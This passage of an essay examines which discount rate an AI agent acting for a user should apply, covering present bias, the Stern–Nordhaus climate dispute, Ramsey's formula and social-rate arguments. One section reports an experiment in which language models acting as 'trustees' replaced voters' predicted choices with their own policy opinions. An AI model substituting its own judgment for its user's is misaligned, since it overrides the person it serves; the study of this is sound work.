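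The long-run criterion also doesn't require a fully consistent inner self. The first refrigerator buyer prefers the $900 model whenever the purchase is some way off, and changes her mind only when she is about to pay. That pattern is enough for her agent to set β to 1. Someone can accept that the pattern exists and still object that her judgement at the checkout has special authority.

The reply is a much weaker justification for making her more patient in general, as Benthall and Shekman suggest. If the second buyer discounts at 10.7% no matter how far off the purchase is, her choices do not conflict in a way that could justify using a 5% rate to advise her. To use 5%, her agent would need her to say, after thinking about it, that she wants to be more patient.

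### When the agent's own opinions get in

An agent that tries to work out what is good for a user may substitute its own views for hers, even if she has a discount rate she would endorse on reflection. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with votes on public policy in *From Delegates to Trustees*. The title's terms come from an old debate about political representation, in which a delegate votes as the people she represents would, while a trustee votes for what she judges best for them.

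GPT-4o generated biographies of 100 fictional American voters. Fulay and colleagues chose ten contested policy questions, including immigration, abortion and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination. Each question had two opposing versions. The researchers first asked the four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) for their own views on every policy without specifying a voter, and called these views the models' defaults.

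As a delegate, the model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good the voter's life would be if the policy passed and if it failed. In one set-up it gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. Fulay and colleagues then added up the scores for each outcome, from u₀ for the first five years to u₅ for the last, using a discount factor α,

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅,

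and cast the vote for the outcome with the higher total. When α is 1, the last five years count as much as the first. When α is 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before, which is a discount rate of about 15% a year. When α is 0, only the first five years count. In the other set-up, the model gave one short-term and one long-term score for each outcome, and Fulay and colleagues varied the weight between them.

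The table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched the model's own default, averaged over both set-ups. The trustee's scores weight the long term heavily.

| Model | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

On average, 59% of the delegates' votes supported more immigration into the United States, compared with 92% of the long-term trustees' votes. The models' defaults leaned liberal, so the gap between delegates and trustees was largest for voters who did not. Among Republican voters, agreement with the default rose from 19% to almost 62%, while among Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for voters who earned under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those who earned over $100,000.

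On the questions where experts agree, the trustees seemed to do better. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican voters' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. Claude Sonnet's agreement with the experts rose by 17 percentage points and Claude Haiku's by 4, though GPT-4o mini's fell. But the models' defaults on these questions almost always matched the expert view, so the experiment cannot show whether a trustee worked out what was good for the voter or voted for its own opinion.

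The longer horizon also does not explain all of the change. One of the invented voters, Margaret, is a staunch Republican in poor health. As her delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65. As her trustee, it scored her life at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term with the pension, and at 50 and 40 without it. The pension scores higher under any weighting of the two terms, so the vote changed because GPT-4o switched from predicting her choice to judging her welfare. Its reasoning as trustee did not mention her belief in self-reliance.

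For another Republican voter, Maria, the weighting did matter. Claude scored universal healthcare at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and not having it at 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. Her vote changes to yes once the long term gets more than half the weight.

Some of the scores were unreliable. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini cast nearly all its votes for allowing genetically modified food, but when the question was whether to ban it, 97% of its votes were for the ban. Fulay and colleagues suspect the model was not capable enough to give stable scores.

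Because the voters are invented, nobody can check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or whether the trustees served their interests. Fulay and colleagues also note that they studied only American politics, and that expert consensus can change. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the larger models generally moved further from their delegate votes than the smaller ones, so greater capability may not solve the problem.

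Fulay and colleagues set the discount factor themselves, so the models' opinions entered through the scores. An agent that only sets β to 1 and takes everything else from its user has less room to substitute its own views. When it chooses a refrigerator for her, the later benefits are mostly savings on her electricity bill. When it decides whether she should go to Lisbon or save for retirement, it also needs to know how much the trip and the extra income would each be worth to her. If it supplies those values itself, its opinions will still affect the decision, even if it uses her considered rate.

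## The Ramsey formula and the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus

The people who will drink from the neighbours' well in a hundred years have neither a revealed rate nor a considered one, because they have made no choices and nobody can ask them to reflect, so an agent buying the solvent tank has to get its discount rate from somewhere else. Governments have the same problem with climate policy, and economists usually start from the Ramsey formula, r = ρ + ηg. In this formula, ρ is pure time preference, and ηg is the discounting due to an extra dollar doing less for people who are richer.

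In 2006 the British government published a review of the economics of climate change by Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank. The Stern Review called for deep cuts in emissions almost at once. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had built one of the first models to link the economy and the climate, also wanted governments to put a price on carbon, but starting low. According to the Cato Institute's *Dasgupta vs Stern*, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta thought that the gap between Stern's conclusions and earlier ones came almost entirely from discounting, and little from new facts about warming or better computer models.

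### From a one-dollar sacrifice to the formula

Suppose everyone in a society spends $30,000 this year and will spend 2% more, or $30,600, next year. Each person could give up $1 of spending now and invest it for a year. The discount rate is the return at which doing so would leave total wellbeing unchanged, with next year's wellbeing discounted at ρ.

A person who gives up the last dollar she would have spent this year loses some wellbeing, which we can count as one unit. An extra dollar next year will do less for her because she will be richer. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about η%. If her consumption grows by 2% and η is 2, next year's dollar brings 1/1.02², or about 0.961 units. If ρ is 1.5%, dividing by 1.015 leaves 0.947 units. To make up for the unit she lost, she needs 1/0.947 dollars next year, or about $1.056, so the discount rate is about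 5.6%.

In symbols, the trade is even when

(1 + r) × (1 + g)^(−η) / (1 + ρ) = 1,

which rearranges to 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η. For rates of a few per cent, the right-hand side is very close to 1 + ρ + ηg, because the remaining terms are products of small numbers. Dropping them gives r = ρ + ηg, or 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5% in this case. With continuous compounding the formula is exact.

A dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the consumption if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. Growth therefore lowers the value of later money even if ρ is zero. With η at 1.5 and growth at 2.5%, a society with no time preference would still discount at 3.75%. If people expect to become poorer, ηg is negative, and r can be negative too.

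The derivation assumes a small sacrifice. A sacrifice large enough to change the economy's growth rate would also change g, and therefore the discount rate used to judge the sacrifice. Stern thinks this matters a great deal for climate policy, because the options lead to futures with very different growth.

### Ethics or interest rates

| | ρ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
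| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% |

Stern chose his ρ on ethical grounds. He sees no good reason to give people less weight because they were born later. He points out that at a ρ of 2%, someone born in 1995 counts for about half as much as someone born in 1960. At Nordhaus's 1.5%, someone counts for half as much if they are born 47 years later.

Stern accepts only the risk of human extinction as a reason for a ρ above zero. If an outside event has a 0.1% chance of ending the human race in any given year, the expected wellbeing of people a year from now is 99.9% of what it would be if they were certain to exist. Each further year reduces it by the same proportion, so the risk has the same effect as a ρ of 0.1%. Over a century, the chance of extinction is nearly 10%, which Stern thought rather high.

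Nordhaus wanted his parameters to describe how people behave. People already trade present consumption for later consumption when they save and invest, and the real return on capital measures the rate at which they do so. He therefore chose values of ρ and η that together reproduce a return of about 5.5%. A model with a much lower rate would predict far more saving than is observed. It could also lead a government to fund projects that return 1.4% when investing the same money elsewhere would leave later generations better off.

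Returns alone do not determine ρ, however. With growth of 2%, a return of 5.5% fits a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 2, a ρ of 3.5% and an η of 1, or a ρ of zero and an η of 2.75. Somebody has to choose one parameter before the return can determine the other. Stern considers it a mistake to infer ρ from market returns, because he thinks society should set it by ethical argument.

Their policies differed about as much as their rates. The Stern Review estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5%, and perhaps 20%, of world consumption every year, forever. Preventing most of it would cost about 1% of world output a year. To meet the Review's target, emissions would have had to fall by about 3% a year, starting almost immediately. Nordhaus used his model to recommend a carbon price of $35 per ton of carbon in 2015, rising later. When he put the Review's ρ and η into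 the same model, the 2015 price rose to $360. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), a survey of the controversy, quotes him as blaming the Review's conclusions on "an extreme assumption about discounting". Stern's rate was far below those in earlier climate-economics models.

The difference in ρ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. The other 2.7 come from η and g. If Stern had adopted Nordhaus's ρ and changed nothing else, his rate would have been 2.8%. The $1 million clean-up in a hundred years would then be worth about $63,000 today, compared with $249,000 at Stern's 1.4% and $4,700 at Nordhaus's 5.5%.

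Nordhaus made the same point with his model. He kept the Review's ρ of 0.1% but raised η to 3 so that the model again matched observed returns, which gave a carbon price of $36 for 2015. Someone can therefore agree with Stern that all generations count equally and still arrive at Nordhaus's policy.

### How much Stern's values would have people save

Dasgupta tested the Review's parameters by asking how much they would require people to save. He imagined an economy with a constant population and no technological progress, in which capital earns 4% a year and everything people produce comes from capital. If they save a share s of their output, then capital, output and consumption all grow at s × 4%. Saving is at the right level when the return on capital equals the discount rate:

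4% = ρ + η × s × 4%.

With a ρ of 0.1% and an η of 1, s is 3.9/4, or 97.5%. The present generation would have to live on 2.5% of what it produces so that its much richer descendants could have even more, which Dasgupta thought absurd. The table shows how the answer changes with each parameter.

| ρ | η | Share of output saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% |
| 1.5% | 1 | 62.5% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 49% |
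| 0.1% | 3 | 32.5% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 31% |

Dasgupta's savings calculation is a better argument against Stern's η than against treating generations equally, though the Cato Institute presents him as ridiculing equal treatment. Raising ρ to Nordhaus's level still leaves people saving 62.5% of their output, while raising η to 3 lowers that to about a third without favouring anyone for being born earlier.

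Stern replied that the result depends on what the imaginary economy is like, as the Review had already said. Later people are richer only if earlier people save, unless technological progress makes them richer anyway, in which case there is less reason to save for them. In 1972 Stern and James Mirrlees had studied an economy with technological progress of 3% a year, in which capital receives 37.5% of income. With a ρ of zero and an η of 2, the best saving rate was between 19% and 29%, compared with 50% in Dasgupta's economy.

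This reply rebuts the 97.5% figure, but it uses an η of 2, whereas the Review used 1. In the long run, the saving rate in such an economy is capital's share of income multiplied by g/r. With the Review's ρ and η, that comes to about 36%. The world saves roughly a quarter of its output, so Stern's parameters still imply a good deal more saving than people do, though not an absurd amount.

A higher η also has awkward consequences, because η determines how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one today. Suppose one person consumes five times as much as another. If η is 2, a dollar is worth 25 times as much to the poorer person, so a transfer from the richer person would be worth making even if up to 96% of the money were lost. If η is 1, the limit is 80%. Few governments redistribute as much as either value implies they should. Stern complained that economists who used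 a high η to discount the future did not mention what it implied for the poor today.

Nordhaus also imagined a flaw in the climate system that would reduce each year's consumption by 0.1% from 2200 onwards, forever. On the Review's parameters, people in 2007 should have been willing to give up 56% of one year's world consumption to remove it. When η is 1, losing 0.1% of consumption matters equally to rich and poor people, so only ρ, and not economic growth, reduces the weight of future losses. At 0.1% a year, ρ reduces that weight so slowly that more than half of the discounted total comes from losses after 2800. A defender of Stern can accept that permanent harm is very bad and still doubt that anyone can forecast it so far ahead.

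### Whose choices the market records

Taking the discount rate from markets is a problem because only people now alive trade in them. Interest rates reflect how households and firms treat their own futures, usually over no more than three or four decades, and not what those people think they owe to strangers in the next century. Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, attributes serious errors in the debate partly to economists overlooking such problems with market information and partly to inattention to how large the damage could be.

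Market returns can also overstate an investment's benefit to society. The profits of a coal-fired power station do not include the damage its emissions cause. Subtracting that damage would lower the return on capital, so using the uncorrected return to judge climate policy ignores some of the damage the policy is meant to prevent.

Someone who still prefers market rates has to choose one. When Stern answered his critics, long-term inflation-protected government bonds in Britain and the United States paid about 1.5%, while shares had returned 6% or 7% over the long run. He argued that the bond rate was more relevant because a carbon price would mostly reduce consumption, not investment. If he was right, a market-based discount rate would be close to the 1.4% he used.

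Part of Nordhaus's approach is still valid despite these objections. Capital earns the same return regardless of who took part in setting the price, and a government that ignores better investments may leave the future poorer. But comparing returns works only if money can later repair or replace what was lost. Stern expects environmental goods to become scarcer and more expensive, so each dollar from an ordinary investment will buy less repair than it would have when the investment was made. If clean groundwater gains 2% a year in value relative to other goods, an agent that discounts at 1.4% should give a litre in a hundred years about 80% more weight than a litre now.

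### When nobody knows the right rate

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman agreed with Nordhaus that the Review's parameters were extreme. His rough guesses were 2% for ρ, 2 for η and 2% for g, which make r 6%. But he thought economists were much less sure of these numbers than they usually admitted, and that this uncertainty was itself a reason to use a lower rate for the distant future.

Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1.4% or 6%. The $1 million clean-up is worth $249,000 today at the first rate and about $2,900 at the second, so its expected value is about $126,000. A single rate of 2.1%, well below the midpoint of 3.7%, would give the same value. The single rate is this low because, after a hundred years, the value at 6% adds almost nothing to the average. Over ten years, the values at both rates contribute substantially, and the equivalent single rate is 3.4%.

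The resulting discount rate falls with the delay, as in hyperbolic discounting, but for a different reason. If it falls because people expect to learn which guess was right, they can later change their plans without being inconsistent. A government that learned nothing and restarted the schedule every year would have the same trouble keeping to its plans as the user had with her physiotherapy.

Weitzman worried most about a small chance of catastrophic warming. The Ramsey formula with steady growth assumes that people will be richer when the damage arrives, but a catastrophe could make them poorer, which would make each dollar of prevention worth more. He concluded that Stern might be right to want strong action soon, though for the wrong reasons.

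Stern came to put most weight on risk too. He compared the cost of limiting greenhouse gases to an insurance premium. For about 1% of world output, governments could keep them below the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. One set of climate estimates gave a 7% chance of eventual warming above 5°C at that level, compared with 24% at 650 parts per million. Someone can find that premium worth paying without deciding whether ρ is 0.1% or 1.5%, although the rate still affects the most they should pay.

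### What experts and governments use

In a survey published in 2018, Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje asked experts who had published on discounting what rate they would recommend for long-term public projects, and 197 responded. The median social discount rate was 2% and the median ρ was 0.5%, though the most common answer for ρ was zero. More than three-quarters of the experts found a rate of 2% acceptable. A 2% rate is much nearer to Stern's than to Nordhaus's, but the experts' recommendations partly reflect their ethical views, and studying discounting does not obviously make someone a better judge of what people owe future generations.

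Nordhaus has changed his parameters as well. The 2023 version of his DICE model, which he built with Lint Barrage, sets ρ at 0.1% and η at 0.95, almost exactly Stern's values. It still discounts climate benefits at about 4.5% a year in the near term, because it adds a premium of about 2.5 percentage points for risk. Much of the old dispute over ρ is therefore now about risk. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that cutting emissions brings the largest benefits when the economy does well, much as shares do. If it brings the largest benefits in a catastrophe, as Weitzman feared, it works like insurance and the premium should be smaller or even negative.

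Circular A-4 is the guidance US federal agencies use to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version calls for results at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate came from the return on government bonds, and the 7% rate from the average pre-tax return on private capital. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a 2% rate that falls slightly in the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to revoke that revision and bring back the 2003 version.

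The British Treasury's Green Book has used a rate of 3.5% since 2003. That is the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for the risk that a catastrophe or other upset wipes out a project's benefits, and 2% for growth, with η at 1. The rate falls in steps for effects more than 30 years away, for roughly the reason Weitzman gave. After a 2025 review of the Green Book, the Treasury planned an independent review of the discount rate.

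The table applies these rates to the $1 million clean-up in a hundred years, which the user can prevent by spending an extra $20,000 on the better tank.

| Rate | Value today | Buy the better tank? |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 2% | about $138,000 | yes |
| US circular of 2003, lower rate, 3% | about $52,000 | yes |
| US circular of 2003, higher rate, 7% | about $1,200 | no |
| UK Green Book, 3.5% falling to 2.5% | about $51,000 | yes |

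An agent told to "use the official rate" could therefore buy either tank in the United States. The British rate starts above the lower American rate but falls over time, so it gives almost the same answer.

### Faster growth or no future

Advanced AI could change two inputs to the Ramsey formula, the growth rate and the risk of extinction. Some economists take seriously the possibility that it will raise growth to 10% a year or more. At 10%, even Stern's ρ and η give a discount rate of 10.1%, and Nordhaus's older values give 21.5%. If AI instead raised the risk of extinction to 1% a year, Stern's ρ would rise tenfold. The table shows what happens to the $1 million clean-up if his η stays at 1.

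| Assumption | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 1.4% | about $249,000 |
| Extinction risk of 1% a year | 2.3% | about $103,000 |
| Growth of 10% for 20 years, then 1.3% | 10.1%, then 1.4% | about $48,000 |
| Growth of 10% for 100 years | 10.1% | about $66 |

The last row is hard to believe, since consumption would have to grow nearly 14,000-fold. In the other rows, the better tank is still worth buying. Also, g should be the growth in consumption of the people who would bear the cost. If AI makes the owners of computing companies rich but leaves the families around the well no better off, g is zero for those families, and the clean-up has a present value of about $905,000 on Stern's parameters.

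A risk of extinction may not last a century either. If AI brings a single 10% chance of extinction in the next decade and little danger after that, the value of the clean-up falls by only about a tenth. A permanently higher ρ would greatly exaggerate this effect. The formula also treats the risk as unaffected by the decision. A decision that makes extinction less likely needs separate treatment, because discounting for the danger would otherwise make preventing extinction look less worthwhile.

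In the simplest model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and society decides when to stop. If η is 1, society should continue for 40 years and accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, it should stop after four or five years, with a risk of about 4%. When η is high, people gain less from extra consumption as they get richer, so they have less reason to risk their lives for it. Stern's lower η therefore supports taking more risk with AI, even though it supports more caution about the climate.

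Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that people have less reason to save if they expect AI will soon make them much richer or kill them, so either expectation should raise real interest rates. They took the low long-term rates of the time as evidence that investors did not expect either outcome soon. Investors could be wrong about AI, and many other things move interest rates.

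In 2025 Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, that means investors came to expect slower consumption growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or extraordinary abundance less likely. An agent that took its discount rate from the bond market would have lowered it slightly after those releases, while one that used the Ramsey formula and expected AI to speed up growth would have raised it.

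## Giving the agent a social rate instead of its user's

An agent could take the social discount rate that governments use for public projects and apply it to everything it does for its user, including decisions that affect nobody else. Suppose she is 30 and has $1,000 to spare, which would grow to about $3,946 by age 65 at 4% a year after inflation. If she discounts at 10.7%, like the second refrigerator buyer, that later sum is worth about $112 to her now, so she would rather spend the $1,000. At 2%, the median rate in the survey of experts, the same sum is worth about $1,973, so her agent would put the $1,000 into her pension.

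### Impartiality between times

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that the time at which a person exists "cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view". *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Robinson, 1990) traces this idea through two centuries of economics. In 1928 Frank Ramsey used it to calculate how much each generation should save to maximize the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. The answer was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Ramsey blamed people's discounting on a weak imagination, but he never recommended saving that much.

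Derek Parfit argued that someone who shoots an arrow into a wood and wounds a stranger cannot excuse himself by saying that the stranger was far away. He thought a victim's distance in time was no better an excuse. He wanted people to account for uncertainty and the greater wealth of later generations separately, since neither reliably grows by the same percentage every year. His argument therefore supports setting only ρ to zero, and an agent that followed it would still discount its user's later dollars if she were going to be richer.

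The argument compares different people, whereas a pension moves money within one person's life. Someone can agree that her great-grandchildren matter as much as she does and still prefer to enjoy herself before she is old. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou's answer was that saving causes no overall loss. It frustrates her preference this year to consume this year, but satisfies the preference she will have next year to consume next year.

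### Counting every self

Caplin and Leahy built a model around Pigou's remark. Suppose the user's life has three periods: youth, middle age and old age. At any age she multiplies wellbeing one period ahead by 0.8 and wellbeing two periods ahead by 0.64. This is a constant rate with no present bias, so she will keep to her plans. Suppose she also discounts the past by the same factors. The table shows the weight she gives each period at each age.

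| Who is judging | Youth | Middle age | Old age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young self | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Middle-aged self | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Old self | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Sum | 2.44 | 2.6 | 2.44 |

When she is young, she can give up 10 units of wellbeing for 12 in old age. Her young self values this trade at 0.64 × 12 − 10 = −2.32 and turns it down. Her middle-aged self would value it at 0.8 × 12 − 0.8 × 10 = +1.6, and her old self at 12 − 0.64 × 10 = +5.6. But only the young self can make the choice, so we can't infer from her behaviour what the other two want. A benevolent decision-maker who counted all three equally would value the trade at +4.88 and accept it. In the bottom row, old age has the same weight as youth, so the decision-maker does not discount between the two.

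Caplin and Leahy argue that people discount the past because people would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than have to do it this evening, and because they forget most of the meals they have eaten. If the later selves ignored the past entirely, the bottom row would be 1, 1.8 and 2.44, and old age would count for more than twice as much as youth.

The agent could rely on her choices today if all her selves agreed. For them to agree, she would have to weight the past by the inverse of the factor she applies to the future, which is 1/0.8, or 1.25, for one period back and about 1.56 for two. The old self's weights would then be 1.56, 1.25 and 1. They fall by 20% a period, just as the young self's do, so the two would rank every plan the same way. Caplin and Leahy find it hard to believe that people weight the past this way. With a more realistic factor of 0.95 a year, a thirty-year-old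 would have to care about four times as much about an apple she ate when she was three as about one she is eating now.

Even a small weight on the later selves can change the answer. If they ignore the past and the yearly discount factor is 0.95, giving each future year's self a twentieth of the current self's weight removes discounting altogether. Over forty years, though, the later selves together get twice the weight of the current one.

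There are reasons to be cautious about this model. Feng and Ke (2018) point out in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* that the past is over by the time anyone chooses, so no choice can reveal how much she cares about it. Middle age also gets the most weight in the table only because it is close to both of the other periods. Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin proposed counting how good each period is to live through and ignoring what her other selves think of it. That would give every period a weight of 1, as Sidgwick's principle does. Caplin and Leahy object that this approach has no connection to the choices people make for themselves.

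### Respecting every generation

Caplin and Leahy assume that everyone is alike, but some people are more patient than others. Economists had already found that this is a problem for a planner who wants to discount at a constant rate and to agree with the present generation whenever its members are unanimous. If the members discount at different constant rates, the planner has to copy one of them and ignore the rest. Averaging their discount factors does not give a constant rate. For example, if two people's yearly discount factors are 0.90 and 0.98, the average is 0.94 for one year and 0.8852 for two, but a constant rate would require 0.94², or 0.8836, for two years.

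Feng and Ke avoid this problem by counting later generations as well. Their planner has to agree with a preference only if everyone in the present generation and every later one shares it, and must give each of those people some weight. A constant rate can meet these conditions if it is low enough. If people's tastes differ and the horizon is long, the planner has to be at least as patient as the person who is most patient about the distant future.

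To see why, suppose that Ana and Ben have an equal say and want different things, and that each will have a descendant with the same tastes. Ana's yearly factor is 0.90 and Ben's is 0.98. A planner with a factor of 0.95 gives each person's kind of consumption a weight of 0.5 this year and 0.475 next year. Ana's own concern for next year accounts for 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 of that, which leaves 0.025 for her descendant. Ben's accounts for 0.49, which is more than 0.475, so his descendant would need a weight of −0.015, and the planner would have to treat that descendant's satisfaction as bad. Only a factor above 0.98 gives both descendants a positive weight.

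Feng and Ke take this as support for a social rate of pure time preference near zero, since a large population will probably include some very patient people. But a result that lets one unusually patient person set the limit for millions seems a fragile basis for policy. The result also depends on people having different tastes. If everyone had the same tastes, the least patient person would set the limit over any finite horizon, and Feng and Ke show that even a small difference in tastes can let the most patient person set it instead.

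The result requires much less of an agent with a single user. In a supplement, Feng and Ke treat the later generations as one person's future selves. If she is present-biased, the highest constant rate her agent can use while respecting all her selves is her own rate with β set to 1, which is O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run criterion. If she has no present bias and discounts at 10.7%, any lower rate gives all her later selves some weight, however small the difference. Her agent could use 2% without going against anything all her selves agree on, but it could equally well use a rate just below her own.

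### What a low rate implies for the old

A social rate also has implications for how to weigh the interests of people who are alive at the same time. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, shows that a society that discounts at less than the market interest rate must care less about the old than about the young.

Suppose the social rate is 1.5% and the market rate is 6%. An extra $1 for an 80-year-old today then counts for as much as an extra $2.44 for an 80-year-old in sixty years. That later person is 20 now and can save at 6%, so $2.44 at eighty is worth no more than about 7.4 cents to her today. If society respects the way she spreads her spending over her life, it should value $1 for today's 80-year-old at no more than 7.4 cents for the 20-year-old. It should prefer giving the younger person $8 to giving the older one $100. (Eden's own figure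 is $6.) Even at a social rate of 2% and a market rate of 3%, $100 for the older person is worth at most $56 for the younger.

Eden also works out how a planner who gives every generation equal weight would divide consumption between young and old. If people discount their own future wellbeing at 4% a year and η is 1, the planner would have 80-year-olds consume about a tenth as much as 20-year-olds. Because people prefer to consume early, shifting consumption towards youth raises lifetime wellbeing for everyone except those already old when the policy begins.

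If people discount their own futures, society cannot treat them equally regardless of birth date, treat them equally regardless of age, and also respect how they plan their own lives. An agent that applies a social rate to everything fails to respect those plans, because it saves more for its user's old age than she wants. If it instead respected people's plans and used the low social rate only to compare generations, it would have to favour the young. A user who asked it to divide a gift between her grandmother and her nephew might be surprised that it gave the nephew more.

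### Whether the agent has the authority

These arguments describe a planner who decides for a society, often a government. David Hume thought that governments exist partly to counteract people's preference for whatever is near, and Pigou called the state a trustee for the unborn. Voters can remove a government that asks too much of them. An agent has no such public role, because it was engaged by one person for a task such as shopping.

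Caplin and Leahy answer a similar objection by arguing that consumer sovereignty is a conclusion and not a starting point. They say society lets people choose for themselves because planners usually know too little and often have agendas of their own. They still think a planner should usually change people's incentives and leave the decisions to them. Suppose a user has a yearly discount factor of 0.90 and the government wants her to save as if it were 0.98. If savings earn 4%, a subsidy that raises her return to 13.2% gives her enough incentive to do so, and she can still spend the money if she prefers. An agent normally has no subsidy to offer, so it has to persuade her or decide for her.

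A better defence comes from the philosopher John Broome, whose argument Robinson applies to discounting. Broome held that liberalism protects a person's act of choosing, but doesn't require someone who has to choose for her to pick what she would have picked. That person should do what is best for her. An agent is in that position when its user has left the discount rate open, but it has to do what is best for that user in particular. Pigou's remark about her later preferences may help it decide, but Sidgwick's principle about the happiness of different people does not. If she has told the agent to spend the $1,000 on a trip, she has made the choice herself.

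The objection therefore rules out using a social rate against the user's wishes, but it does not show that her own rate is good for her. The agent can still tell her what she is giving up by keeping her own rate.

Telling her that the agent discounts at 2% would help only a little. The agent would not be deceiving her, but few people would realize from that number that $1,000 is about to go into their pension. Telling her is also not the same as getting her permission. It would be better for the agent to show her the choice, $1,000 now or about $3,946 at 65, and let her change the rate.

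If the user understands the choice and agrees to the lower rate, the agent has her authority to use it. But the rate is then her own considered rate, which she adopted because the ethical argument persuaded her. She could also change her mind later, and it is hard to see how an agent that depends on her consent could refuse her. Her consent would mean less if every agent she could switch to used the same rate.

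### Citizens and consumers

A user might vote for a government that discounts at 2% and still want her agent to use 10.7%. In 1963 the economist Stephen Marglin argued that people want a lower rate for public projects than for their own purchases. He thought the government should do what its present citizens want, and he called Pigou's distrust of their time preferences "authoritarian".

Such a user need not be inconsistent. Caplin and Leahy credit Marglin and Amartya Sen with showing how altruism can lead people to vote for more patience than they show in private. Suppose she values a dollar for someone in the future at 10 cents, and a dollar for a living neighbour at 15 cents. She could invest $1 to give future people $2. If she does this alone, she pays $1 for something worth 20 cents to her, so she keeps her money. Suppose instead that 1,000 people vote on whether each of them must invest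 $1. By her own values, the cost is her $1 plus 15 cents for each of the other 999, or $150.85. The benefit is 10 cents for each of the $2,000 that future people receive, or $200, so she votes yes.

An agent that inferred her private rate from that vote would get it wrong. If it invested her dollar and nobody else contributed, she would give up the dollar without the 999 other contributions that made doing so worthwhile. Investing would be worthwhile if the other 999 people's agents invested too, but somebody would have to arrange that.

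Marglin's distinction does not refute the argument from impartiality, because it concerns what citizens want, not what they owe to later people. If people, as citizens, wanted society to use the same rate they use as consumers, his method would give a high social rate. The philosopher John Rawls thought that a democratic decision about saving deserves no special respect, since the future generations it might harm have no vote.

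### Favouring oneself

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in *Discounting, morality, and gaming* (1999) that impartiality can demand very large sacrifices. If ρ is zero and there will be endless generations, a sacrifice today that brings each of them even a tiny gain is worth making, because the gains never stop. However much the present generation invests, short of its entire income, it ought to invest more. Arrow did not think morality could require this. He appealed to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people may give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would.

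That permission does not by itself give a yearly discount rate. If a user counts herself ten times as much as anybody else, people in 50 years and people in 500 years both count a tenth as much as she does, which looks more like present bias than like ρ. This weighting also doesn't solve Arrow's problem, because endless gains will eventually outweigh a loss that counts tenfold. A steady yearly rate requires her concern to fade from each generation to the next. If it halves every thirty years, the rate is about 2.3% a year.

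In *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, Andreas Mogensen considers a defence of this kind, which he calls discounting for kinship. He argues that people can care more about nearer generations because of their relationship to them, as a parent puts her own child first, without thinking that later generations have a lower moral status. An agent has no descendants, so it could apply such a discount only on its user's behalf, and only if she wanted it to. Mogensen also finds limits to the approach, but he thinks they largely disappear when a decision concerns the whole global community. Few decisions that a user hands to her agent are of that kind.

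Parfit thought a discount rate was the wrong way to express a limit on sacrifice. In his view, people who believe no generation has to give up more than a certain amount should say so, and not pretend later benefits matter less. An agent could follow this advice by counting everyone's wellbeing equally and capping the share of its user's money it spends on distant strangers.

Arrow's objection is about sacrifices for other people, so it does not weaken the case for putting the $1,000 into her own pension, unless her later self counts as someone else. It is also about how much she has to give up to help them. Even if she is free to spend the money on herself instead of helping people in the next century, that does not make it acceptable to let solvent leak into their well.

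## One rate for the user's own costs, another for harm to others

An agent could also use its user's revealed or considered rate for her own gains and losses, and a social rate for harm to other people. Under this mixed rule, her impatience can affect the agent's choice of refrigerator for her, but it doesn't reduce the weight the agent gives to the damage to the neighbours' well.

The rule needs a way to separate the two kinds of cost. In his work on choice engines, Sunstein distinguishes internalities, which are costs people impose on their future selves, from externalities, which are costs they impose on others. A choice engine could count externalities by default or only when the user asks. Sunstein (2024), in *AI, Reducing Internalities and Externalities*, defends freedom of choice for internalities and extends it to externalities only "to some extent". This distinction assumes that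 the user at seventy is the same person as the user today. Sunstein openly accepts that assumption but grants that someone who sees a life as a series of selves might not.

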